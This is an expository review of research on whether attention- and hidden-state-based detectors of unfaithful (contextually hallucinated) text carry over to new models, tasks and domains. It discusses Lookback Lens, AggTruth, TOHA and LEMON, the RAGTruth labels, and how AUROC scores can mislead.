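# Do internal detectors of unfaithful text transfer to other models, tasks and domains?

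## What internal detectors measure and what transfer means

Language models often work from a document that the user supplies, such as a news article to summarize, search results that should contain an answer, or a business record to turn into a paragraph. The text they write can still include claims that the document contradicts or does not support. Such text is *unfaithful*, and many papers call it contextual hallucination. An *internal detector* is a classifier that flags unfaithful text using signals from inside a language model (its attention weights or hidden states) rather than the text alone. Researchers usually train each detector on one model and a few datasets, but the models and documents in use keep changing. Whether a detector still works after a change depends a good deal on what changed.

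### Unfaithful text and closed-book error

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A news article reports that an airline ramp agent started work at 5 a.m. and was due to finish at 2:30 p.m. A small model's summary adds that the agent had been working overtime, that he was reportedly exhausted, and that the airline is investigating. The article contains none of this. The three stretches of text that make these claims are the unsupported *spans*, and the rest of the summary may be sound.

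A span can also be unfaithful without any invented material. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about ultrasound scans. The source passage recommends 3D scans between weeks 20 and 32 and says that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer puts the best pictures between weeks 20 and 32. Both numbers appear in the source, so a search for numbers that don't would miss the error.

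In a *closed-book error*, by contrast, the model has no document and gets a fact wrong from memory, as when it names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Faithfulness is also separate from truth. A summary that repeats an article's mistake is faithful but false, and an answer that adds a correct fact missing from the passage is unfaithful even though it is true. Niu and colleagues mark such additions as unsupported, reasoning that models often get detailed facts wrong and hold outdated ones, but they attach a separate tag for users who would rather accept them.

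*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) bases its detector on the hypothesis that unfaithfulness is related to how much attention a model gives the document. In a closed-book task, the model answers from memory and has no document to attend to. Bar-Shalom and colleagues test their detector on RAGTruth, where the model has a source, and on two closed-book datasets, Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA. A good score on the closed-book datasets suggests that the detector picks up errors of some kind, but is weak evidence that it picks up unfaithfulness.

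### Attention heads, hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector per token, the *hidden state*. Llama-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta used throughout this literature, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Each layer also contains *attention heads*, which work in parallel and assign a weight to each earlier token. For any one token, a head's weights sum to one, so more weight on the document leaves less for the answer so far. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. Chuang and colleagues reduce each head to one number per token, the *lookback ratio*, which compares the head's average attention to the document with its average attention to the answer so far.

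The classifier on top is usually simple. A *probe* is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on hidden states. With input numbers v₁ to vₙ, a common version computes

score = σ(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Chuang and colleagues use the same formula with lookback ratios in place of hidden states.

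The formula also makes a detector awkward to move to another model, because weight 500 applies only to input 500 of the original model. Llama-2-13B, the next size up, has 1,600 heads, so a list of 1,024 weights is too short for it, and nothing guarantees that head 500 has the same function in both models.

Researchers use internal detectors mainly because they need less computation than having a second language model judge each response. Bar-Shalom and colleagues think a separate judge requires too much computation to run while a response is still being written. Their attention-based detector added 6 to 8% to generation time on Llama-2-13B.

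### Span labels and RAGTruth

Before training, somebody has to mark which spans are unfaithful. RAGTruth, the corpus that Niu and colleagues built, is the most common source of such marks in the studies discussed here. It has 2,965 inputs in three tasks:

- Question answering: everyday questions from MS MARCO, a collection built from search queries, each with three retrieved passages.
- Summarization: news articles, partly from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and partly more recent.
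- Data-to-text writing: an overview of a restaurant or nightlife business, written from a structured Yelp record (opening hours, parking, outdoor seating and so on) and up to three customer reviews.

Six models responded to every input: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B, and Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models produced 17,790 responses, in which annotators marked 14,289 spans. They marked at least one span in about 29% of the question-answering responses, about 30% of the summaries, and 69% of the data-to-text responses. By model, the share of responses with a marked span ranges from roughly 14% for the two OpenAI models to 66% for Mistral-7B.

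Two people labelled each response independently, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Because careful readers often disagree about where an unfaithful span lies, no detector can match such labels perfectly. Some labels also depend on convention. When a field in a Yelp record is empty and the model writes that the business lacks the feature, Niu and colleagues count the claim as unsupported. Another team could reasonably decide otherwise, and a detector trained on one team's labels and tested on the other's would then score lower because the rules differ.

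Later papers use modified versions of RAGTruth. The test data in *LUMINA* (2025) include responses by Llama-3-8B, which another group collected and labelled later. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) drops the data-to-text task because its input is not ordinary prose. Two results reported on RAGTruth may therefore cover different models and tasks.

It is cheaper to have a strong language model do the labelling. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions, and GPT-4o then marked the unsupported spans. In human checks, a majority of evaluators accepted GPT-4o's judgment on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers. I would not compare these figures with the RAGTruth ones, because the evaluators of the summaries saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely.

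Bar-Shalom and colleagues used a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-32B, to label the responses of three models that RAGTruth does not cover. They then audited 90 responses containing 220 flagged spans. The judge did well on summaries. On the other two tasks, its main error was flagging claims that the source supports. For example, it marked a "starting at $14" price as unsupported, although a customer review mentions $14 for the first mimosa.

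Labels also depend on the unit of text. Chuang and colleagues score some detectors on spans that are either entirely faithful or entirely unfaithful, and others on eight-token windows, which count as unfaithful if they contain even one unsupported token. The window test is closer to real use, where nobody knows the span boundaries in advance. It is also harder, and scores from the two tests are not comparable.

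### Four kinds of move

A detector can move to a new task, for example from question answering to summarization, or to a new domain, where the task stays the same but the subject matter changes. For instance, *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses both RAGTruth and DelucionQA, a set of questions about car manuals. A detector can also move to a model of a different size in the same family, such as from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, or to a different family, such as from Llama to Qwen.

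Experiments often make several of these moves at once. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests moves between RAGTruth's three tasks separately from moves between RAGTruth and SQuAD, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. Even so, switching datasets usually changes the labelling rules as well as the subject matter.

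In the main experiment in *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom and colleagues train on five models and test on a sixth, rotating through two Llama, two Mistral and two Qwen models. The training set therefore always includes a model from the same developer as the held-out one. The experiment shows transfer to an unseen model, but it doesn't cleanly test transfer to an unseen family.

### Which model changes: the reader or the writer

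"Cross-model transfer" is also ambiguous, and much of the disagreement over the evidence comes from this ambiguity. Detection involves a *generating model*, which wrote the text, and a *reading model*, which supplies the internal signals. They can be the same model, but they don't have to be, because any open model can process a finished text and produce attention weights and hidden states for it.

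One kind of transfer test changes the reading model and keeps the text fixed. Chuang and colleagues do this in their detection test from 7B to 13B. According to a footnote, Llama-2-7B wrote the responses and the 13B model then processed them. The advantage is that the words and labels are identical, so a fall in the score must come from the change in internal signals or from the rule that translates them. But the 13B model is reading text that it might never have written, and Chuang and colleagues argue, when explaining their choice of training data, that attention weights are more meaningful when a model has generated the text itself.

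In another kind of transfer, the reading model stays fixed and the generating model changes. For example, an open model such as Llama-2-7B could read answers by GPT-4, whose internals are not available to outsiders. The detector still receives signals from the model it was trained on, so there is no need to map one model's internals to another's. However, it may fail on the new text, because a different generating model may have a different style and make different mistakes.

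In *LEMON*, the model and the text change together, because the detector reads each model's attention over that model's own responses. The test is realistic, since a developer would monitor a newly released model this way, but its results are harder to interpret. If the score drops, the new model's attention may be organized differently, or its errors may be harder to detect.

### AUROC and the alarm threshold

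Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here a positive case is an unsupported span. A score of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Take three unsupported and three supported spans, with higher scores meaning greater suspicion:

| Span | Original score | Score plus 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported A | 0.50 | 0.90 |
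| Unsupported B | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Unsupported C | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Supported D | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Supported E | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Supported F | 0.10 | 0.50 |

There are nine ways to pair an unsupported span with a supported one. A and B each outrank all three supported spans, which makes six correct pairs. C outranks E and F but not D, which makes two more. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

However, a detector needs a threshold to decide which spans to flag. With a threshold of 0.30 and the original scores, it flags A, B and D, catching two of the three unsupported spans and raising one false alarm. Suppose every score then rises by 0.40, as might happen if a new reading model gave generally higher values. The order of the spans is the same, so the AUROC is still 8/9, but all six scores now exceed 0.30 and the detector flags every span. A large enough downward shift would make it flag nothing.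 A paper can therefore report an unchanged AUROC after transfer even though the detector is useless at its old threshold.

The reverse mistake is to take a high detection rate as evidence that a detector transfers. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP, a detector that combines attention to the document with a measure of how strongly the model's stored knowledge affects its output. They ran it with Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another dataset of document-based answers, using settings tuned on RAGTruth. It caught 87% of the unfaithful responses, but its AUROC was 50%, no better than chance. They attribute the high detection rate to a low threshold of about 0.15. With settings tuned on Dolly itself, the AUROC rose to 62% and ReDeEP still caught 87% of the unfaithful responses.

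## The case that attention ratios carry over between tasks and model sizes

In 2024, Chuang and colleagues reported that Lookback Lens, a detector trained on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions, also worked on that model's summaries and, after a conversion step, on Llama-2-13B. Lookback Lens has since become a standard comparison in work on transfer. The original results show transfer, but performance drops substantially on the larger model in one of the two tests, and a later group could not reproduce one of the transfers between tasks.

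### The ratio and the argument for it

Suppose a document has N tokens and the model has already written m tokens of its answer. For each attention head, the detector computes

C = (total attention to the document) / N

A = (total attention to the answer so far) / m

lookback ratio = C / (C + A)

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a 500-token document and 20% to a 20-token answer. The average attention per document token (C) is 0.0016, the average per answer token (A) is 0.01, and the ratio C/(C + A) is 0.14. When the answer reaches 100 tokens, the same 80/20 split gives a ratio of 0.44. With a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token document, the ratio would be 0.29. The ratio therefore depends on the lengths of the document and the answer as well as on the model's attention, and both lengths usually change with the task.

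In Llama-2-7B, each token of the answer has 1,024 ratios, one per head. The detector averages each head's ratios over all the tokens in a span and passes the 1,024 averages to a logistic classifier. A high output means the span is probably supported. More attention to the document suggests support if the head's weight is positive and a lack of support if it is negative.

Chuang and colleagues argue that the lookback ratio is more likely to transfer than a hidden state because it captures a higher-level pattern. The ratio measures the same balance of attention in every head of every model, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single number in a hidden state has no fixed meaning outside its own model. The classifier also has only 1,024 inputs, compared with 4,096 for one layer's hidden state, so it is less able to memorize details of the training set.

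It is less clear that the ratio measures use of the document. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) point out in *AggTruth* that Lookback Lens counts the entire prompt as context, including the instructions and the question. Models also tend to have *attention sinks*, tokens that attract a large share of attention but carry little meaning. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) found in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that the strongest sink was almost always in the prompt and was typically the marker that opens the input. A head that puts most of its attention on that marker can have a high lookback ratio even if it doesn't attend to the document.

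### Moving between question answering and summarization

Llama-2-7B wrote the summaries and answers in the training data, and GPT-4o labeled them. The questions were from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and each came with three passages, with the relevant one in the middle. GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers to be fully supported. Chuang and colleagues decided against HaluEval, an existing dataset, because GPT-3.5 had written its unfaithful examples and people had written the faithful ones, so a classifier could have scored well by telling the model's writing from people's.

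In the test with given spans, the unsupported spans are the phrases that GPT-4o marked. The supported spans are the text before the first marked phrase, the text after the last, or a whole response with no marks, so they are likely to be much longer. Averaging over a long span smooths out the ratios, and the ratios drift as an answer grows, so a classifier might get some of its score from a span's length and position. The test with eight-token windows removes the difference in length.

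The table gives AUROC in percent for the ratios and for a classifier on layer-28 hidden states, the comparison detector that the researchers expected to be strongest. The last column shows the score of the same kind of detector trained on the target task.

| Test text | Move | Input | Own task | After the move | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given spans | Questions to summaries | Lookback ratios | 91.2 | 85.3 | 88.8 |
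| Given spans | Questions to summaries | Hidden states | 91.4 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Given spans | Summaries to questions | Lookback ratios | 88.8 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| Given spans | Summaries to questions | Hidden states | 83.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 |
| Windows | Questions to summaries | Lookback ratios | 87.1 | 66.1 | 85.3 |
| Windows | Questions to summaries | Hidden states | 97.3 | 57.7 | 95.2 |
| Windows | Summaries to questions | Lookback ratios | 85.3 | 66.0 | 87.1 |
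| Windows | Summaries to questions | Hidden states | 95.2 | 58.8 | 97.3 |

With given spans, attention ratios score slightly higher than hidden states when the detector moves from questions to summaries, and hidden states score higher when it moves from summaries to questions. The hidden-state detector trained on summaries scores higher on questions than on summaries, presumably because the questions are easier. A fairer way to measure what a detector loses by moving is therefore to compare it with one trained on the target task, rather than with its own score on the original task. On summaries, the moved ratio detector scores 3.5 points lower than the one trained there, while the moved hidden-state detector scores 0.3 points higher. On questions, the ratios lose 9.2 points and the hidden states lose 6.7. These results do not support the argument that ratios transfer better.

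The window results support this, with the ratios scoring 8.4 and 7.2 points higher than the hidden states. The choice of layer doesn't explain the gap, since Chuang and colleagues also tried several single layers, four layers joined together and averages over all 32, and none reached 60%. But a detector that scores 66% is still weak. A text-only classifier trained on the same summaries scored 64.9% on the question-answering windows, only about a point less than the ratios, although it did much worse in the other direction (53.0%). All of these scores come from single runs, so a gap of a point or two could be noise.

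The own-task scores for windows look too high. Windows are harder than given spans, yet the hidden-state detector scores 97.3% on windows and 91.4% on spans. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test halves. The results on the 13B model also raise this suspicion.

### From the 7B model to the 13B model

The 7B classifier expects 1,024 ratios, but the 13B model supplies 1,600. Even when two models have the same number of heads, matching them by position doesn't help: Bar-Shalom and colleagues later compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B on one token and found almost no correlation between lookback ratios at the same positions. Chuang and colleagues instead fit a *head mapping*, which works as follows:

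1. Llama-2-7B writes the responses, and both models process them.
2. For each training example, record the average lookback ratio of all 1,600 heads in the 13B model and all 1,024 heads in the 7B model.
3. For each 7B head, fit a linear regression that predicts its ratio from the 1,600 ratios of the 13B model.
4. On new text, run the 13B model, convert its 1,600 ratios into 1,024 estimated 7B ratios, and give these to the 7B classifier without changing its weights.

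The mapping needs no labels for faithfulness. It does need text that both models have processed, and it has about 1.6 million coefficients.

Some algebra shows what the mapping has to achieve. Write x for the 13B ratios, Mx + c for the estimated 7B ratios, and w and b for the 7B classifier's weights and constant. The score before the final squeeze into the range from 0 to 1 is

w · (Mx + c) + b = (Mᵀw) · x + (w · c + b)

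The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier on the 13B model's heads, with 1,600 weights. With least squares, fitting each 7B head separately and then combining the predictions gives the same result as fitting the combined score directly, so the procedure is equivalent to training a 13B detector to predict the 7B detector's scores. It can succeed even if no single 7B head has a counterpart in the 13B model, as long as the 13B heads together can predict the 7B detector's score.

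According to an appendix, the classifier has a penalty that keeps its weights small, but the head mapping uses ordinary least squares, which has none. With 1,600 inputs, this risks overfitting. If each of the 1,000 summaries supplied one training example, the regression could fit all of them exactly even if the two models had nothing in common. Splitting each response into several spans gives more examples, but they resemble one another. The lack of a penalty may explain some of the performance lost in transfer.

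The next table compares a detector trained on the 13B model's ratios with one trained on the 7B model's ratios and transferred using the mapping. In both cases, the 13B model processes the test text. In the same-task rows, the training set is about 2,500 other questions from Natural Questions.

| Test text | Trained on → tested on | 13B-trained | 7B-trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given spans | Questions → summaries | 84.0 | 73.5 | 10.5 |
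| Given spans | Summaries → questions | 84.3 | 78.2 | 6.1 |
| Given spans | Questions → other questions | 93.3 | 80.6 | 12.7 |
| Windows | Questions → summaries | 60.4 | 58.8 | 1.6 |
| Windows | Summaries → questions | 60.8 | 60.5 | 0.3 |
| Windows | Questions → other questions | 63.7 | 62.4 | 1.3 |

Chuang and colleagues describe the cross-model results as only slightly worse, and they write that the moved detector comes even closer to the 13B-trained one when the task stays the same. The same-task detector does score highest of the moved detectors, but its gap to the 13B-trained detector is the largest of the three with given spans and falls between the other two with windows.

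The gaps for windows are small mainly because the 13B-trained detector is already poor on them. It scores 63.7%, far below the 87.1% that the 7B detector reached on question-answering windows from its own dataset. Neither the change of model nor the new arrangement of passages in the training questions seems to lower the score on given spans, where the 13B-trained detector gets 93.3% and the 7B detector 91.2%. Near-copies shared between the two halves of the 7B data would explain why the 7B detector is far ahead on windows but not on spans. If so, the fall from 87.1% to 66.1% in the earlier table greatly overstates the effect of changing tasks. On the 13B model, training on summaries instead of questions lowers the score on question-answering windows by only 2.9 points. The bigger problem is that lookback ratios do not separate faithful from unfaithful text very well in short windows of fresh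 text, whatever the training task.

These scores cover only a change in the model that reads the text. The evidence on text the 13B model wrote itself is that using the detector to choose among candidate continuations raised the share of correct summaries by 3.2 percentage points on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries.

### How many heads the detector needs

A detector that relies on a few heads would be easier to transfer than one that needs hundreds. Chuang and colleagues ranked the 7B model's heads by the size of their weights, retrained the detector on the top ones and repeated the task transfer with given spans. From questions to summaries, the top 10 heads gave 71.2%, 50 gave 82.3% and 100 gave 82.8%, against 85.3% for all 1,024. From summaries to questions, the top 10 came close to the full set, at 79.2% against 82.0%. No single block of layers matched the whole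 model. The middle layers did best, with layers 13 to 16 reaching 81.2% and 78.2% in the two directions, while layers 1 to 4 reached 69.6% and 64.0%.

The detector also works better with a mix of positively and negatively weighted heads. When it was transferred from questions to summaries, the 100 heads with the most positive weights reached 75.4% and the 100 most negative reached 74.4%, both well below the mixed set of 100. Reduced attention to the document therefore doesn't fully account for unfaithful text. Chuang and colleagues suggest that positive heads keep an answer tied to the document and that negative heads keep it consistent with itself.

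### A retest, and a version that looks only at the passage

Matys and colleagues drop the comparison with the answer and use only the attention that each head gives to the supplied passage. They try four ways of reducing that attention to one number per head:

- Sum: the total attention to the passage.
- CosSim: how closely the head's pattern of attention over the passage resembles those of the other heads in its layer.
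- Entropy: how widely the head spreads its attention.
- JS-Div: how far the head's distribution is from the average for its layer.

The detector is a logistic classifier trained on attention ratios averaged over eight-token windows. It also uses the passage's share of the input as a feature, since attention to the passage tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Each token's ratios come from the attention at the following step, because a token cannot affect the attention pattern until the model has chosen it.

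Their test is stricter than the original in one respect, because a detector trained on one dataset is tested on another dataset for the same task before it is tested on the new task. The extra question-answering dataset, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from more than one passage. GPT-4o again supplied the labels. The table gives AUROC in percent for Llama-2-7B. The first three score columns are for detectors trained on Natural Questions (NQ), and the last three are for those trained on CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM).

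| Detector | NQ → HotpotQA | NQ → XSum | NQ → CNN/DM | CNN/DM → XSum | CNN/DM → HotpotQA | CNN/DM → NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, released classifiers | 55.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 72.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 75.2 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 71.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| AggTruth Sum, selected heads | 72.3 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
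| AggTruth Sum, all heads | 72.7 | 58.2 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 72.2 | 66.0 |

In the retest, Lookback Lens scores close to the 66.1% that Chuang and colleagues reported when it is trained on questions and tested on summaries. When it is trained on summaries and tested on questions, both versions score at or just above chance, compared with 66.0% in the original paper. Hidden states do better than Lookback Lens in this second direction, although they had looked much worse on windows in the original paper.

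Matys and colleagues suspect that counting the whole prompt as context makes Lookback Lens fragile when the input changes. That is plausible, since summarization and question-answering prompts have different instructions, and AggTruth, which sums attention over the passage only, reaches 66.0% on Natural Questions. But AggTruth also differs from Lookback Lens in other ways, including the added feature and the step at which it takes the attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

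AggTruth's choice of heads also inflates its results. The paper tests several selection rules, which include keeping heads whose weights exceed the weight on a column of random numbers, keeping heads whose values correlate most with the labels, and applying a penalty that sets weak weights to zero. These rules need only the source data, but the paper then picks the best rule for each case by its average shortfall on the three test sets, two of which came from the target task. Someone moving a detector to a task without labels could not make that choice. With all heads, AggTruth Sum scores 58.2% on XSum, less than the retrained Lookback Lens. Its advantage when transferring from summaries to questions hardly depends on head selection.

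Results on three other models are mixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, AggTruth's JS-Div version, trained on summaries, scored 85.3% on Natural Questions, against 76.8% for layer-24 hidden states, but the hidden states did better on HotpotQA, 86.0% to 76.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, a hidden-state detector trained on summaries fell as low as 31.6% on HotpotQA, so far below chance that it tended to rank supported windows as more suspicious than unsupported ones. AggTruth Sum scored 74.9% in the same test. The best way to summarize attention as a number also varied by model, so a developer would have to choose again for each new one.

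Matys and colleagues got their best scores using about half the heads or more, although using 10 to 20% of them sometimes worked nearly as well. This broadly agrees with the original finding that the signal is spread over many heads.

### Detectors that average a handful of heads

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, reach a different conclusion with a detector called TOHA. It treats each head's attention as a network of tokens in which stronger attention means a shorter link. It then finds the links with the smallest total length that connect every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. A large total length means the answer is weakly connected to the prompt. TOHA ranks heads by how much greater this length is for unfaithful examples than for faithful ones, then averages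 the lengths from at most 10 of the top heads. It has no weights to train, and 50 labelled examples are enough to choose the heads.

In the plots for Llama-2-7B, the same three heads stood out on every dataset, and in Mistral-7B the same four did. Choosing heads on CNN/Daily Mail and testing them on XSum, or the reverse, changed the score by no more than the variation between runs. This is a modest success, because Mistral-7B's scores on those datasets were already only about 60% and 66%, with standard deviations of 9 and 5 points.

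Many of the chosen heads are *copying heads*, also called induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. When there is no earlier occurrence, such a head attends to the first token of the input instead. Bazarova and colleagues found more attention to the first token in unfaithful examples. A lookback ratio would count that attention as attention to the document, so in these heads a higher ratio could indicate unsupported text. This might explain some of the negative weights in Lookback Lens without appealing to self-consistency.

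Other results cast doubt on the idea that the same small set of heads works everywhere. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) tested how well detectors transfer between CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, with Gemma-2-9B reading the text. Lookback Lens kept some of its accuracy, but the highest-ranked heads differed between the two datasets.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with TOHA, reports a broader test. Qwen3-8B processed existing answers from six sources, including medical, financial and general questions. Each detector's heads or layer were selected using about 150 labels from one source, and the detector was then tested on the other five. TOHA's average score fell from about 61% to 55%, and a version of Lookback Lens fell from about 66% to 51%, which is practically chance. However, that version takes a plain average of the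 ratios of at most 10 heads and cannot give heads opposite signs, so the result is weak evidence about the original classifier, which has 1,024 weights. The averaged version scored 31% on RAGTruth when its heads were selected on COVID-19 questions, which suggests that the ratios of those heads had the reverse relationship to unfaithfulness there.

Choosing heads by their function was more stable. *INTRYGUE* (2026) starts from the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions and adjusts it by how active the copying heads are. In the six-source test, it needed labels only to decide how many copying heads to use, and it lost about a point on average when moved to new sources. A similar variant of TOHA uses the four strongest copying heads and needs no labels. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, this variant nearly matched full TOHA with Llama-2-7B (89% against 90%) but scored 12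 points lower with Mistral-7B.

A stable choice of heads does not guarantee a useful detector, though. INTRYGUE scored between 38% and 41% on DROP, one of the six sources, regardless of which source supplied its setting. Many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic, so a correct answer may contain a number that a copying head cannot copy because it is not in the passage.

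## The case that the signal is shared but sits in different places in each model

Lookback Lens attaches each of its weights to a numbered attention head, so it needs a fitted conversion step before it can run on another model. Two detectors from 2026, LEMON and CHORD, are based on the idea that different models produce similar internal signs of unfaithful text, but in different places. If so, a detector that doesn't depend on where the signs appear could run on a new model without conversion. It is easy to prove that the places are arbitrary. The similarity of the signs has to be tested by experiment, and the results are well above chance but uneven.

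### Why heads and hidden states have no common order

Each head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens and multiplies it by its own block of the layer's output weights. The layer then adds up the results from all H heads:

attention output = A₁V₁O₁ + A₂V₂O₂ + … + A_H V_H O_H

Here A is a head's attention weights, V is the information it takes from each token (its *values*), and O is its block of output weights. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so if heads 1 and 2 were swapped along with their weights, the model would write exactly the same text. Bar-Shalom and colleagues build LEMON around this symmetry. The 32 heads in one layer of Llama-2-7B have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, and training doesn't favour any one of them. In some newer models, groups of heads share weights, which restricts the possible swaps but doesn't rule them out.

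A detector with one weight per head does depend on the order. Suppose a model has two heads with lookback ratios of 0.8 and 0.3, and a detector gives them weights of 4 and −3, with no constant. The detector's output is

σ(4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.3) = σ(2.3) ≈ 0.91

so it rates the span as probably supported. After the swap, the same detector computes

σ(4 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.8) = σ(−1.2) ≈ 0.23

and rates the span as probably unsupported, although neither the text nor the model's behaviour has changed.

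Layers are different: their order matters, because each one works on the output of the one before. But a layer's number means little across models, since layer 20 is near the end of a 22-layer model and halfway through a 40-layer one. LEMON ignores layer numbers too, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe as a modelling choice and not an exact symmetry.

The coordinates of a hidden state are arbitrary, like the order of heads. If someone shuffled the 4,096 coordinates in Llama-2-7B and applied the same shuffle to every weight that reads or writes them, the model's output would stay the same. Rotating the whole space, so that each new coordinate is a blend of the old ones, would also preserve the output in Llama-style models if the normalization scales were first folded into the neighbouring weights. A probe trained on the original coordinates would stop working after either change, but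 the distances and angles between hidden states would stay the same, which is a reason to build a detector on those relations.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a small test in *CHORD* that fits this account. They trained three standard hidden-state detectors on each of three models with about 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral-3), whose hidden states all have the same length. Each detector did well on the model it was trained on and fell to nearly chance on the other two. A difference in length therefore can't be the main reason that probes fail to transfer. But the test can't show whether the models hold the same information in different coordinates or hold different information.

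### Heads at the same position in two models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues found the near-zero correlation between heads at the same positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by comparing an error that both models made. A business record in RAGTruth lists a restaurant in Santa Barbara that closes on Mondays and keeps different hours on different days. Both models wrote that the restaurant opens at the same times from Monday to Sunday, and the annotators marked the claim as unfaithful in both responses. "Sunday" is a single token in both models, which allows a direct comparison.

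Across the 1,024 pairs of heads, the correlation for that token was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30, for example, had a ratio close to the maximum in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Mistral-7B.

This headline figure is for one token, but an appendix repeats the comparison for 104 unfaithful words that both models wrote in response to the same input. The average correlation was 0.07 and the highest was 0.19. These figures are good evidence against moving a detector by matching positions, but they are no evidence that the signal is shared, because two models with nothing in common would also have a correlation near zero. Evidence that it is shared has to come from detectors that work on new models.

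### How LEMON ignores head order

LEMON treats the attention in a response as a graph and scores it as follows:

1. Make each token a node, and link each response token to the earlier tokens it attends to. Each link carries a table with one attention weight for every head in every layer. Drop weak links, with a cutoff of 0.1.
2. Merge all the prompt tokens into one node, and merge the response tokens into windows of eight. Add to each window the average probability that the model gave to its tokens.
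3. Update each window's table by combining it with the tables of the earlier nodes and links that feed into it. Use the same small network for every head and layer.
4. Pass information along the sequence of windows, separately for each head.
5. Average the results over all heads and layers, and convert the average into a score for the window.

The order of the heads doesn't affect the result because every head goes through the same network before the averaging. The averages can still preserve information about how the heads differ. Suppose, in a simplified version of the earlier example, that the network returns each head's ratio and its square. For two heads with ratios of 0.8 and 0.3, the averages are 0.55 and 0.365, whichever head comes first. If both heads had a ratio of 0.55, the averages would be 0.55 and 0.3025, so the detector could still distinguish the two cases.

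Lookback Lens worked best with a mixture of positively and negatively weighted heads, but LEMON's design can't assign a negative weight to a specific head, such as head 13 in layer 30. It can treat two heads differently only if their attention patterns differ in the response being checked. LEMON also merges the whole prompt into one node, so, like Lookback Lens, it doesn't separate the document from the instructions.

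Steps 3 to 5 describe the simpler of two versions, in which heads never exchange information before the final average. In the other version, the update also lets heads and layers influence each other, in a way that still doesn't depend on head order. The simpler version did slightly better on unfaithful text (an average of 69.4% against 67.8%), and the LEMON scores below are for this version unless stated otherwise. The other version did better (65.0% against 63.3%) when Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would get a model to produce harmful content. Each result comes from a single random seed, so such small differences may not mean much.

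### LEMON on models it was not trained on

LEMON's main test holds out each of the six models in turn. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used no labels from the held-out model, even to choose settings. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over RAGTruth's three tasks. The token-probability baseline needs no training and flags windows of improbable tokens. The "fixed order" version uses the same graphs as LEMON but replaces the order-ignoring updates with ordinary networks that depend on each head's position.

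| Held-out model | Who labelled its responses | Token probability | Fixed order | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | People | 57.8 | 56.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | People | 52.3 | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Mistral-7B | People | 67.6 | 58.3 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Qwen2.5-32B | 58.3 | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.6 | 51.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.1 | 59.1 | 66.3 |
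| Mean | | 59.8 | 58.7 | 69.4 |

LEMON had the highest average on every model, but on Mistral-7B it led token probability by less than a point and did worse than it on both summaries and data-to-text writing. Three other detectors, trained respectively on lookback ratios, hidden states and an attention graph without LEMON's order-ignoring updates, averaged between 48 and 52%. The lookback-ratio detector reached 57% after a step that tried to match attention heads between models.

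The comparison with the fixed-order version is the most direct evidence for the argument about head order, because both versions use the same graphs and training procedure. But order might not explain all of the 10.7-point difference. LEMON also uses one small network for every head, so it has far fewer weights to fit than a network that handles each position separately, and less opportunity to memorize its five training models. An order-dependent network of similar size would help separate the two explanations.

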